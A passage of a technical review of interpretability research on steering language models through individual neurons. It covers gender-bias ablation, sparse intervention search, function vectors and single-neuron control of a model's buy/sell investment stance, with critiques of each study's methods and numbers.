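$$\text{score} = \frac{a}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left.\frac{\partial\, p(\text{expected word})}{\partial a}\right|_{\frac{k}{20}a}$$

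They ranked the neurons on stereotypical prompts alone, as someone trying to remove a bias would, and then ablated the top 10 or 50. The table gives the average probability of the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral option ("they" or "person"). The three add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the combined probability the model gives to those options.

| Model and intervention | Stereotype: expected | opposite | neutral | Fact: expected | opposite | neutral |
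|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Zero top 10 | 63.6 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Zero top 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Zero 50 random | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Set top 50 to average | 61.5 | 31.2 | 7.3 | 88.2 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-7B, none | 63.7 | 26.6 | 9.7 | 90.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Set top 10 to average | 58.6 | 29.0 | 12.4 | 86.8 | 10.7 | 2.5 |
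| Set top 50 to average | 49.8 | 32.8 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Zeroing 10 neurons in Llama had little effect on either stereotypical or factual predictions. Zeroing 50 lowered the stereotypical answer by 21 points, most of which went to the neutral option, as someone trying to remove bias would hope. But the factual answer also fell by 12 points. Llama ranked the right answer first on every factual prompt before the ablation, but failed to do so on about one in ten afterward.

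The results give no sign that the ablation affected stereotypes more than facts. The probability of the expected answer fell by 21 percentage points on stereotypical prompts and 12 on factual ones, but factual predictions started closer to certainty, where the same push changes a probability less. Odds allow for this difference. The odds of the expected answer fell from about 2.1 to 0.9 on stereotypical prompts, a factor of 2.4, and from 10.8 to 4.0 on factual ones, a factor of 2.7. These odds are rough because they are calculated from average probabilities.

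The result was worse for OLMo, where setting the top 50 neurons to their averages lowered the stereotypical answer by 14 points and the factual answer by 33, although the researchers had chosen the neurons for their role in stereotypes. OLMo then preferred the right answer on only 73% of factual prompts, down from 99%. In Llama, setting the neurons to their averages did much less damage than setting them to zero, so some of the damage from zeroing may arise because these neurons are rarely at zero.

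Removing 50 random neurons doesn't have this effect, but this control has the same weakness as the one in the GPT-2 experiments. Zeroing a random neuron probably changes the model's activations much less than zeroing a selected one.

A more direct test of whether the two kinds of gender can be separated used only neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical prompts and for none of the factual ones. Veloso and Schütze set the top 50 of these to zero in Llama. The stereotypical answer went from 67.7% to 68.0%, and no prediction changed. The neurons that matter for the stereotype seem to be those that also rank highly for factual prompts. The small effect is partly to be expected, because excluding the shared neurons leaves lower-ranked ones with weaker effects.

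Stereotype and word meaning are likely to share neurons because both can affect the choice of gendered word through the same neuron. One neuron in OLMo's last layer suppresses "she", "her" and "woman" when active and promotes "spokesman" and "handsome". It ranked highly for pronouns after names, after nouns such as "sister" and after occupations. If a neuron that promotes "she" has an activation of 1 for "woman" and 0.4 for "nurse", ablating it removes both contributions. To remove only the 0.4, an intervention would have to act earlier in the model or depend on the input.

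The ablation can also affect grammar. In OLMo, Veloso and Schütze gave the model prompts about stereotyped people that call for a pronoun, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", and looked at the ten most likely next tokens for each prompt. After they ablated only five neurons, personal pronouns among these tokens fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs, which make no sense in that position, rose from 232 to 344.

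### How a bias benchmark can hide the damage

A benchmark that tests only for stereotypes cannot distinguish a model that has become fairer from one that has lost information about gender. In both cases "she" becomes less likely after "nurse", so a model that no longer encodes the meaning of "woman" could still get a perfect score.

StereoSet, which both Yu and Ananiadou and Veloso and Schütze used, has a partial safeguard. Each item offers a stereotypical completion, an anti-stereotypical one and a meaningless one. The combined score is

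$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \cdot \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

where LMS is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one, and SS is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model that chooses at random between sense and nonsense therefore loses points. But the unfiltered edit in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison had the highest StereoSet score of all, 70.4, in a model that could no longer do arithmetic. Guarding against nonsense in this way is clearly not enough, and StereoSet has no items that test whether the model still knows the gender of a mother.

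DiFair, an existing benchmark, does test for this. Some of its sentences contain clues to a person's gender and others contain none, and a good model should favour one gender only when there is a clue. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 10 neurons in Llama, the gap between masculine and feminine words shrank from 45.6 to 40.3 points on sentences with a clue. On sentences without one, it shrank from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect on StereoSet was not significant either, even with 50 neurons zeroed. The harm therefore carried over to other benchmarks more than the benefit did, but the samples were small, with 49 and 63 sentences from DiFair and 104 from StereoSet.

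### Feminine, masculine and neutral sets

Shared neurons are less of a problem for researchers who want to control gendered wording rather than remove a bias, because a neuron that promotes "she" is useful for writing "she", whatever the reason it does so. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for three sets of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, one each for feminine, masculine and neutral text.

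They worked with two collections of sentences. InclusiveGender has 8,600 sentences per category, each of which contains a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun, and GCGender has 4,176 sentences in total. To score a neuron for a gender $g$, they combined three measures that compare its activations on text of that gender with those on the other two. The first is the standardised difference in means,

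$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the activations. The others compare how often the neuron is positive and how large its mean is in relative terms. A neuron joined a set only if that gender had its highest score and it passed several thresholds, including $d_g \geq 0.5$. That is not very selective. If activations followed a normal distribution, a neuron exactly at this threshold would be more active on a feminine token than on another token in only 64% of pairs.

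The selected neurons were concentrated in the early layers. In Qwen, the first six of 28 layers held 78% of them on InclusiveGender and 91% on GCGender. In Llama, the first six of 32 layers held 47% and 41% respectively, and the last six held another 42.5% on GCGender. You et al. report that they typically selected less than 0.5% of neurons. If that is a share of all MLP neurons, it would be up to about 2,300 in Llama and 2,650 in Qwen. The number depends heavily on the data, and Llama's percentages on GCGender are consistent with a total as small as 73.

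The paper describes both activating and masking neurons, but in the main experiment the researchers only masked them. They asked the model to rewrite a sentence in, for example, a feminine form while they deactivated the masculine and neutral sets. The prompt alone already produced most of the effect, so the relevant measure is how much masking added.

It added little to the word counts. In Qwen on InclusiveGender, feminine terms rose from 7.98% to 8.15% of all words when the target was feminine. The largest gain was in Llama, from 7.55% to 8.44%. For neutral rewrites, the share of neutral terms rose only in Qwen on InclusiveGender, from 14.19% to 14.42%, and fell or barely changed in the other three cases.

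Some of the masculine results don't support the claim of selective control. For Llama on InclusiveGender, the paper reports that feminine terms fell by 0.65 points, but its percentages show that they rose by that amount, from 0.89% to 1.54%. For Qwen on GCGender, the percentages of all three kinds of term rose. But Qwen wrote fewer masculine terms per answer, 0.83 instead of 0.89, and their share increased only because the answers became shorter.

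The effect depends on the selection thresholds. When You and colleagues raised the threshold for $d_g$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain for feminine terms on GCGender fell from +0.07 points to −0.01. They compared their neuron sets only with sets from two other selection methods, not with random neurons.

The better evidence comes from two annotators who checked 200 examples without knowing which outputs came from the masked model. They judged the target gender correct in 99.0% and 94.4% of the masked outputs, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without masking. When making "The police officer said they would handle their responsibilities themself" feminine, the unmasked model used "the police" and "she", while the masked model used "policewoman" and "herself". One annotator judged that masking reduced the share of outputs that preserved the meaning from 93.4% to 85.9%, but the other saw a slight improvement.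 In one printed example, a chairwoman became "the man" instead of a chairman.

### Why the studies find gender in different layers

| Study | Units | How the researchers ranked them | Where the top units or examples were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Stream coordinates at the occupation word | Effect of taking their value from a gendered word | Embedding and first layer |
| Yu and Ananiadou | MLP neurons and attention coordinates | Contribution to the gendered word, then trial ablation | Layers 11 to 20 of 32 |
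| Veloso and Schütze | MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | Layers 23 to 31 of 32 |
| You and colleagues | MLP neurons | Difference in activation between kinds of text | Mostly the first six layers |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the different ways of ranking neurons. Ranking by activation tends to select neurons that respond to particular words in the input. The sentences used by You and colleagues all contain gendered or neutral terms, and an early neuron that responds to "she" or "policewoman" separates them well. Suau and colleagues had likewise found that the best detectors of a keyword were in early layers. Ranking by contribution to the output tends to select neurons that promote "she" or "woman" in the output, and these are usually in late layers. The examples from GKnow are skewed further towards late neurons because Veloso and Schütze chose neurons that the logit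 lens could interpret, and the logit lens shows only a write vector's direct effect on the output.

The findings fit together if gender passes through the model in stages and each ranking picks out a different part of that path. Early neurons would recognise the noun, attention would carry its gender to the end of the sentence, and later neurons would turn it into a word. Yu and Ananiadou describe roughly this path in Llama-7B, where one coordinate of an attention head in layer 18 is an important link. The findings on middle-layer attention heads in GPT-2 also agree with this account.

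The numbers differ because the researchers chose most of them. Yu and Ananiadou chose to edit 50 neurons, Veloso and Schütze chose to ablate 10 or 50, and the size of You and colleagues' sets depends on their thresholds. Only the 4% in GPT-2 Small came from testing how many units reproduce a whole effect. None of these numbers is an estimate of how many units represent gender.

### Can ablation remove the bias alone?

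Veloso and Schütze warn against using ablation alone to remove gender bias without first filtering the neurons. Yu and Ananiadou's positive result doesn't contradict this, since they did filter, but they filtered for damage to arithmetic and activity at the start token, and neither criterion protects factual gender. Editing their 50 neurons may have left factual gender intact, or the edit may have been too weak to show much effect of any kind. Running GKnow's factual prompts on their edited models would settle this.

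The GPT-2 experiments have the same gap. Suau and colleagues made "he" as likely as "she" after "The nurse said that" by holding a few units at fixed values, but they left out occupations that are gendered by definition. Their results therefore don't show what the same units would do after "The policewoman said that". If those units work like the shared neurons in Llama and OLMo, they would make "he" more likely there too.

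It may still be possible to separate stereotype from meaning, though not by switching off whole neurons. Veloso and Schütze cite Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), who used probes to remove the stereotypical signal from a model's representations and keep the factual one. A direction spread over many units can be close to what "nurse" adds to the representations and far from what "woman" adds, even if every unit contributes to both.

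## Searching for the smallest set of units that works

The gender neurons in Llama and the expert units in GPT-2 came from rankings that score each unit separately, which can't show how few units would be enough to steer the model. The alternative is to search for a set directly, varying which units are in it and how much to change each one's activation.

In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched an LSTM for the smallest set of units that could flip the number of a verb or the gender of a pronoun, and needed only about five or six of its 1,300 units. In July 2026, Ernst and colleagues ran the same kind of search on current transformers with a method called Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI). It gives the most direct measurement so far of how few units suffice, though its units are coordinates of attention heads'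 outputs, not MLP neurons.

### Why good units can fail together

Ernst and colleagues illustrate the problem with their small network, which copies its input $x$ onto two branches and multiplies them. The table shows what happens at $x = 1$ when someone pushes the shared input, one branch, or both.

| Push on the shared input | Push on one branch | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | – |
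| −3 | 0 | (−2) × (−2) = 4 | +3 |
| +1 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | +2 |
| −3 | +2 | 0 × (−2) = 0 | −1 |
| +1 | +2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | +7 |

Pushing the shared input by −3 or by +1 has the same effect when nothing else changes. But combined with the push on the branch, −3 lowers the output below its starting value, while +1 raises it by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The remedy is to re-estimate the effects after each change. At the start, the output rises by about 2 for each unit of push on the shared input. After the branch is pushed by +2, this slope is 4, so a new estimate accounts for the interaction.

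Transformers contain many such products because attention multiplies values by weights, and both depend on the text. Nonlinear functions between layers also create interactions. When Ernst and colleagues pushed pairs of units from different layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the correct French translation scored highest when they pushed the two units with different strengths. Multiplying every unit's push by the same factor would have missed that combination.

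### How the search works

For English-to-French translation, for example, Ernst and colleagues prepare 100 prompts that show ten words with their translations before the word to translate (ten-shot prompts) and 100 that show only the word, posed as a question (zero-shot prompts). Nothing in a zero-shot prompt indicates that the answer should be in French.

For each unit $i$, they compute the difference between its average activation on the two kinds of prompt, at the last token:

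$$a'_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{ten-shot}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{zero-shot}}$$

They then calculate the gradient $g_i$ of the right answer's logit with respect to the unit on the zero-shot prompts. The product $e_i = g_i\,a'_i$ estimates how much the logit would rise if the unit shifted as it does when the examples are present. For example, a unit that shifts by 0.5 and has a gradient of 2 would raise the logit by about 1.

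The $n$ units with the largest $e_i$ form the starting set. Each unit gets a push of $s_i a'_i$, where the scale $s_i$ is 1 for units in the set and 0 for all others. The search then adjusts the scales to minimise

$$\log \sum_j e^{f_j} - f_y$$

where $f_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $y$ is the right answer. This is the negative log probability of the right answer. Minimising it works better than maximising $f_y$ alone, because a push that raised every logit equally would raise $f_y$ without making the answer any more likely.

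At each step, the algorithm recomputes the gradient with the current pushes in place and adjusts the scales to lower the loss, keeping at most $n$ of them nonzero. A unit from outside the set can therefore replace one inside it. The search takes up to 50 steps, and Ernst and colleagues run it ten times from slightly different starting points to reduce the chance of getting stuck with a mediocre set.

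They also modify the gradient they use to choose the starting set, because the ordinary gradient of a deep network can change abruptly when the activations change slightly. For instance, they treat the divisor in normalisation as a constant, and they halve the gradient where the model multiplies two activations. In the small network above, gradient times input gives $2x \cdot x = 2x^2$, which is twice the actual output, and halving corrects this.

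### Function vectors, the method to beat

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found another way to make a model perform a task without examples. They averaged each attention head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task. Then they gave the model prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured

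$$p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{head set to its average}) - p(\text{right answer})$$

A task's function vector is the sum of certain heads' average outputs on that task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are the ten heads out of 448 with the largest effect across tasks. Adding the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model, raised accuracy on zero-shot prompts from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks. With 100 heads in Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both tests used only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Researchers still find heads in this way, as in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026).

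Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure in the layers above and doesn't write the answer itself. This helps explain how a small intervention can be enough for a whole task. The model can already translate a word, so the intervention only has to indicate which task to do.

### Results on twelve tasks

Ernst and colleagues used twelve of those tasks. In the six they call abstractive, the answer isn't in the prompt, as with naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. In the six extractive tasks, the model picks one of three words, such as the only fruit or the word in the middle. They tested on zero-shot prompts that the search had not used, usually 200 per task, and checked only the first token of the answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

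| Intervention | Abstractive: Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Extractive: Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 3 | 12 |
| Function vector at a third of depth | 36 | 16 | – | 43 | 41 | – |
| Function vector at best layer | 57 | 33 | – | 63 | 43 | – |
| 64 units, no refinement | 66 | 53 | 72 | 73 | 65 | 74 |
| 64 units, DSI | 89 | 87 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
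| 2,560 to 4,096 units, DSI | 90 | 89 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

With 64 units, DSI got at least 70% on every task in every model. These units make up 0.04% of those considered in Qwen and 0.09% in Gemma. Allowing 40 to 64 times as many units, to match the number of coordinates in the residual stream, added at most three points to any average.

When the researchers skipped refinement, they kept the starting set and tuned one strength for all its units. Scores fell by 14 to 34 points, so interactions between units matter a good deal. The refined sets included many units that the initial estimate had left out. Their total push was not consistently stronger or weaker than that of the starting sets, so refinement is unlikely to help merely by pushing harder.

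It is less clear that the modified gradient helps. Among the unrefined sets of 64 units, those chosen with the ordinary gradient did slightly better in three of the six columns, although Ernst and colleagues write that the modified gradient contributes consistently.

Most tasks needed fewer than 64 units. In Qwen, accuracy on many tasks was already high with 4 to 32 units, and it often matched the model's accuracy with ten worked examples in the prompt. It is striking that so few units can replace those examples, although the DSI search itself uses far more than ten, drawing on 100 labelled questions and 100 ten-shot prompts.

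These set sizes are upper limits on the number of units needed, because the search can miss a better set. In an earlier version of the paper, accuracy on English-to-French translation in Llama was 2% without intervention, 77% with 8 units, 80% with 16 and 64% with 32. A search allowed 32 units can still choose any set of 16, so an ideal search would do at least as well as with 16 on the prompts it optimises for. Either the search missed a better set, or the larger set fitted those prompts too closely and worked less well on new ones.

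### One set with two jobs

The earlier version also contains a case study of what the units in a set do. Ernst and colleagues searched for units that make Qwen put a verb into the past tense, and separately for units that make it copy a word. They then split the past-tense units into those that were also in the copying set and those that were not.

| Units pushed in Qwen 3 8B | Past tense, sets of 16 | Copying, sets of 16 | Past tense, sets of 64 | Copying, sets of 64 |
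|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Whole past-tense set | 84% | 74% | 92% | 69% |
| Only those shared with copying | 3% | 96% | 3% | 90% |
| Only those specific to past tense | 1% | 55% | 52% | 28% |

In the sets of 16, neither the shared units nor the specific ones could produce the past tense alone, but together they reached 84%. The shared units plausibly make the model answer with the word in the question, while the specific ones change its form. If so, these units are useful only in combination. This would also help explain why a zero-shot prompt needs several units even for a simple task, since they have to specify both what to work on and what to do with it.

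However, the units don't divide neatly by function. The units specific to past tense raised copying from 20% to 55% in the smaller sets, and they produced the past tense about half the time in the larger sets.

### What the comparison with function vectors shows

DSI's lead over function vectors may not mean that a few units steer better than a dense vector, because the two methods also choose their values differently. DSI tunes every push to make the right answers more likely, while a function vector is a sum of averages, taken from the same heads for every task, with no such tuning. The unrefined sets are a somewhat fairer comparison, and they lead by only nine points on Llama's abstractive tasks (66% against 57%). Even they have an advantage, because DSI uses the right answers to choose their units.

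The function vector results for Qwen also seem inconsistent. The highest accuracy on any extractive task was 97% when the vector was added a third of the way through the layers, but only 88% when the best layer was used for each task. If the best layers had been chosen on the test prompts, the maximum could not have fallen. The researchers may have chosen them on other prompts, or one of the figures may be wrong. Gemma 3 has no function vector results because it applies an extra normalisation after attention, so the vectors can't be added in the usual way.

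Here too, an intervention can be both sparse and dense. Each coordinate of a head's output has a fixed write vector, as an MLP neuron does. In Llama and Qwen, pushing 64 coordinates in one layer is therefore the same as adding one vector to the residual stream, and that vector is generally nonzero in every coordinate. DSI limits how many write vectors can contribute to it.

### Spreading the units over layers

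DSI can also combine units from several layers, which a single steering vector can't. To measure what this adds, Ernst and colleagues repeated the search using only the units of one layer, a third of the way up the model. One layer was enough for an effective intervention with 64 units or more, but sets drawn from the whole model did substantially better when there were fewer units.

Part of this gain may come from the choice of layer. Picking the best layer for each task improved function vectors in Llama from 36% to 57% on abstractive tasks, so a third of the way through the model is often a poor place to intervene. A fairer test would compare the sets spread across layers with the best single layer.

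Even sets of eight units involved several attention heads. The number of heads may be more meaningful than the number of units, because the coordinates within a head, like those of the residual stream, can be rotated without changing what the model does. If five of DSI's units belong to one head, a rotation could turn their combined push into a push on a single unit. Ernst and colleagues describe their results as evidence for localised processing at the level of neurons, but for these units the results better support localisation at the level of heads.

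### Longer texts need more units

In the twelve tasks, a push at one token has to produce one correct token. Ernst and colleagues also tried AxBench, a benchmark where a model must work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the search compared 72 texts that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept with 72 texts that lacked it. It tuned the pushes to make the texts with the concept more likely. The researchers then applied the pushes at every token except the start-of-text marker.

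Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. GPT-2's endless "bird", with 200 units fixed, would presumably have scored zero for want of fluency.

DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it could use as many units as the residual stream has coordinates (2,304 in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger). It did as well with 1,024 units. With 64, it did worse and only matched the weaker dense baselines. So 64 units were clearly too few for whole answers, though they had been almost as good as thousands for producing a single token.

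Longer text is probably harder for this method because the same push has to suit every position in a sentence. To save computation, the search was also less thorough, with two starting points instead of ten and at most 30 steps instead of 50. This may account for some of the extra units.

Results varied widely between concepts. With 256 units in Gemma 2 9B, first-person words scored 1.64 and references to music and songs scored 0.84. Both count among the successes, since Ernst and colleagues kept only concepts above 0.75 for closer study. Each score comes from just five instructions, with another five used beforehand to set the strength, so small differences between single concepts mean little.

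### Related concepts share units

For 150 concepts that DSI could induce in Gemma 2 9B, Ernst and colleagues measured how much the sets of 256 units overlapped and grouped concepts with similar sets. This gave 26 groups covering 135 of the concepts. One group contains semiconductors, particle physics and biochemical compounds, and another contains expressions of surprise, enthusiasm and playful sounds. Suau and colleagues had found the same kind of overlap among units that detect related concepts, such as "chair" and "table", whereas Ernst and colleagues found it among units chosen only for their effect on the output.

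The grouping is far from perfect. The largest group has 14 concepts, including property ownership, past-tense verbs, cities and victories in competitions. We should also expect some overlap whatever the units represent, because texts about related subjects share many words, and the search is designed to make those words more likely.

Some units have little to do with any particular concept. The same 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they make up at least a quarter of a typical set. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these units support shared processes for expressing a concept in text. But the texts with the concept came from GPT-4o-mini, and the paper's description suggests that the texts without it came from Gemma. If so, every comparison also included differences between how the two models write, and the 81 units might simply make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini. A search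 with both kinds of text from the same model would separate these explanations.

### Effective units need not be the usual ones

DSI selects units that produce the right output when pushed, and these may not be the units where the model normally represents the task. Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 to a total when worked examples are present, one more unit adds 1, and the model performs the task when the total reaches 5. If the search may use only one unit, it will pick the strong one, which is the easiest to steer with, and multiply its shift by five. But removing that unit when the examples are present lowers the total only from 11 to 10, and the model still performs the task because the other 100 units supply most of the total.

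De Cao and colleagues suspected something like this in their LSTM, where the information seemed to be stored in units the search had not found.

DSI is partly related to normal processing because it pushes each selected unit by a multiple of that unit's own shift between zero-shot and ten-shot prompts. It therefore can't push a unit that doesn't respond to the examples at all. But the search sets no limit on the multiple and may even reverse the shift, so a selected unit can end up at a value it would never have when the model reads real examples.

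Success on new questions is good evidence that the units trigger a general procedure, because only promoting particular French words would not produce correct translations of other words. It is much weaker evidence that the model relies on these particular units. Several different sets evidently work, since the large unrefined sets reached 80% to 88% on the abstractive tasks even though refinement replaces a good part of their members.

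Ablation would be a better test of whether the model relies on these units. One could hold DSI's 64 units at their zero-shot averages while the model reads ten examples. If accuracy barely fell, the units would be sufficient but not necessary, like the expert units in GPT-2. A control with random units matters just as much, because DSI tunes so freely. The main comparison has no condition that picks 64 units at random and optimises their strengths as carefully as those of DSI's units. If random sets also did well, the small number of units needed would be evidence of how easily a model can be pushed into a task, more than of which units represent it.

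## Steering with one neuron: controlled tests, full sweeps and replications

In 2026, researchers and hobbyists tried to steer language models by pushing a single neuron, the smallest set a search could return. Some of their results spread widely on social media. Because one neuron has to produce the whole effect, these experiments depend heavily on the strength of the push.

### Measuring a push

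To push a neuron by a given dose (the length of the push relative to that of a typical stream vector), Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, raise its activation by

$$\Delta a = d \cdot \frac{m}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the dose, $\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ is the length of the write vector, and $m$ is the median length of the stream vectors after the neuron's layer, measured on a reference passage while the model runs normally. The median excludes the first token because its vector is far longer than the others in many models.

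Suppose $m$ is 20 and the write vector has length 0.5. A dose of 0.3 then raises the activation by 0.3 × 20 / 0.5 = 12, so the neuron adds a vector of length 12 × 0.5 = 6, or 30% of 20, to the stream. If this vector is at right angles to the stream, the stream's length grows by only about 4%, to $\sqrt{20^2 + 6^2} \approx 20.9$. The larger change is in its direction, which turns by about 17 degrees.

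Because $m$ depends on the reference passage, the same dose can mean slightly different pushes in two studies.

### Why strong pushes ruin the text

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, offers a theory of when a push on one neuron controls a model and when it only breaks the output. The theory measures pushes against a "coherence budget", the length of the stream divided by the length of the write vector. In the example above the budget is 40, and a dose of 0.3 uses 12 of it. The effect of the push comes down to one number, the cosine of the angle between the stream and the write vector. As the dose rises, the cosine climbs quickly at first and then levels off. For a stream that starts at right angles to the write vector, ordinary geometry gives

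$$\cos\theta = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1+d^2}}$$

Normalisation then shrinks everything the stream held before the push to $1/\sqrt{1+d^2}$ of its former size.

In an invented example, the context gives the right next word a lead of 5 logits over a word that the neuron promotes. A stream of the same length pointing entirely along the write vector would favour the neuron's word by 10 logits. At dose $d$, the right word's lead is then $(5 - 10d)/\sqrt{1+d^2}$.

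| Dose | Cosine | Original content kept | Right word's lead | Odds of the right word against the neuron's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.0 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 96% | 1.9 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 89% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 71% | −3.5 | 1 to 34 |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 62% | −4.7 | 1 to 108 |

At a dose of 0.3, the neuron's word becomes likely mainly where the context didn't strongly favor any word, and the text stays grammatical. At a dose of 1, it becomes the most likely word almost everywhere, whether or not it fits the sentence. Experimenters usually apply the push at every token, so the model keeps repeating the same words, much as GPT-2 ended up repeating "bird" with 200 units fixed.

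According to Liu's theory, coherent control is possible only if the dose that triggers the behaviour is lower than the dose at which the output collapses. A neuron can therefore strongly influence a behaviour and still be useless for steering, because the output collapses before the behaviour appears.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suggest a further reason for the damage. The residual stream combines the contributions of everything the model is computing, so they suspect that a push on it also alters unrelated features and amplifies noise. They propose intervening on three attention heads instead. Their hypothesis is about pushes on the stream in general, but it may also apply to pushes on an MLP neuron, because the neuron's output is added to the stream.

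### Investment advice

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used one neuron to control how strongly a model leans towards buying or selling shares. They gave the model the name of one of 427 firms with equal numbers of matched favourable and unfavourable pieces of evidence, in random order, and required it to answer "buy" or "sell". Their score is

$$\pi = \frac{\text{buys} - \text{sells}}{\text{buys} + \text{sells}}$$

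A model that always buys scores 1, one that always sells scores −1, and 0 is neutral. The evidence is balanced, so a score far from 0 reflects the model's own bias toward buying or selling.

To find a neuron to steer with, they computed how sensitive the difference between the "buy" and "sell" logits was to each MLP neuron, and kept the most sensitive neurons as candidates. They then pushed each candidate by different amounts on one group of firms, and used the results to estimate the push needed to reach each of a range of target scores. They tested those pushes on a second group of firms and chose the candidate whose scores came closest to the targets.

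In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate was neuron 4099 in layer 23, with a typical error of 0.038 on the $\pi$ scale. The next three candidates had errors of 0.048, 0.054 and 0.079, and each could also move the model all the way from selling to buying. Neuron 4099 therefore steers this decision well, but nothing suggests that Qwen's investment stance is stored specifically in that neuron.

The table shows what the chosen neuron did in each model. "Calibrated" means the researchers set the push to bring the score as close to 0 as possible.

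| Model | Score without push | Score when calibrated | Decisions changed | Scores the neuron could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% | −0.99 to +1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% | −0.91 to +1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | +0.095 | +0.010 | 21.1% | −0.82 to +0.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | No push needed | 0% | −0.97 to +0.99 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.029 | No push needed | 0% | −1.00 to +1.00 |

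These are large effects. Qwen went from buying 79% of the time to just under half the time, and in all five models the score moved steadily in one direction as the push grew. The 0.585 change in Qwen's score means that a net 29% of decisions switched from buy to sell. Almost exactly that share of decisions changed, so nearly all the changes were in the intended direction.

DeepSeek is different because the push changed many of its decisions in both directions. Its score moved by only 0.085, equivalent to a net switch of about 4% of decisions, but 21% of its decisions changed. Roughly 13% must therefore have gone from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy. DeepSeek reasons at length before it answers, so a small change early in the reasoning may be enough to reverse the conclusion.

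Park and colleagues ran two useful checks. A push might make a model neutral by making it ignore the evidence, so they varied the evidence from four unfavourable items to four favourable ones and fitted the curve

$$\pi(x) = \tanh\big(k(x-\delta)\big)$$

where $x$ is the balance of evidence, $\delta$ is the balance at which the model is undecided, and $k$ is how sharply it responds. In Qwen, calibration moved $\delta$ from −0.346 to 0.019, while $k$ rose slightly from 1.806 to 1.978. Qwen still responded to the evidence, and it now became undecided when the evidence was balanced.

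They also tested the models on seven benchmarks at three settings each. The largest fall was 1.6 percentage points, and no fall was statistically significant after correcting for the 105 comparisons. The push was zero in 14 of those comparisons, so the model could not have got worse. The others used moderate pushes, aimed at scores between −0.3 and 0.3, so they don't show how much the extreme settings harm benchmark performance.

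The push also changed the reasons the models gave. Given the same evidence about Boeing, Qwen recommended buying without the push, citing a defence contract and better production, but with the push it recommended selling, citing weaker cash flow. However, the prompt asks for the decision before the reason, so Qwen may have produced a reason to fit the decision it had just written.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Qwen received only a firm's name and a reporting period, wrote its own search queries, chose passages from an earnings call and then wrote a memo with a recommendation. With the push, the share of queries that sought bad news rose by 88% and the emphasis on bad news in the passages Qwen opened rose by 41%, both before it made any decision.

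Neutrality in this setting took a push of −34.42, three times the −11.44 that had worked on the simple prompts. The researchers had to recalibrate for the new task, and they warn that other tasks may need the same. (These numbers are raw activations. Without the lengths of the stream and the write vector, there is no way to compare them with a dose of 0.3.)

Park and colleagues report no control with random neurons, which is the study's main gap. All the listed candidates had already passed the sensitivity screen. A forced choice between two words is about the easiest thing to steer, as the pronoun tests in GPT-2 showed, and a great many neurons might shift the model's choice. A control would draw neurons at random, calibrate each just as carefully, and measure how much of the range from −1 to 1 they could cover while the model still gave valid answers.

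### A more distant chatbot

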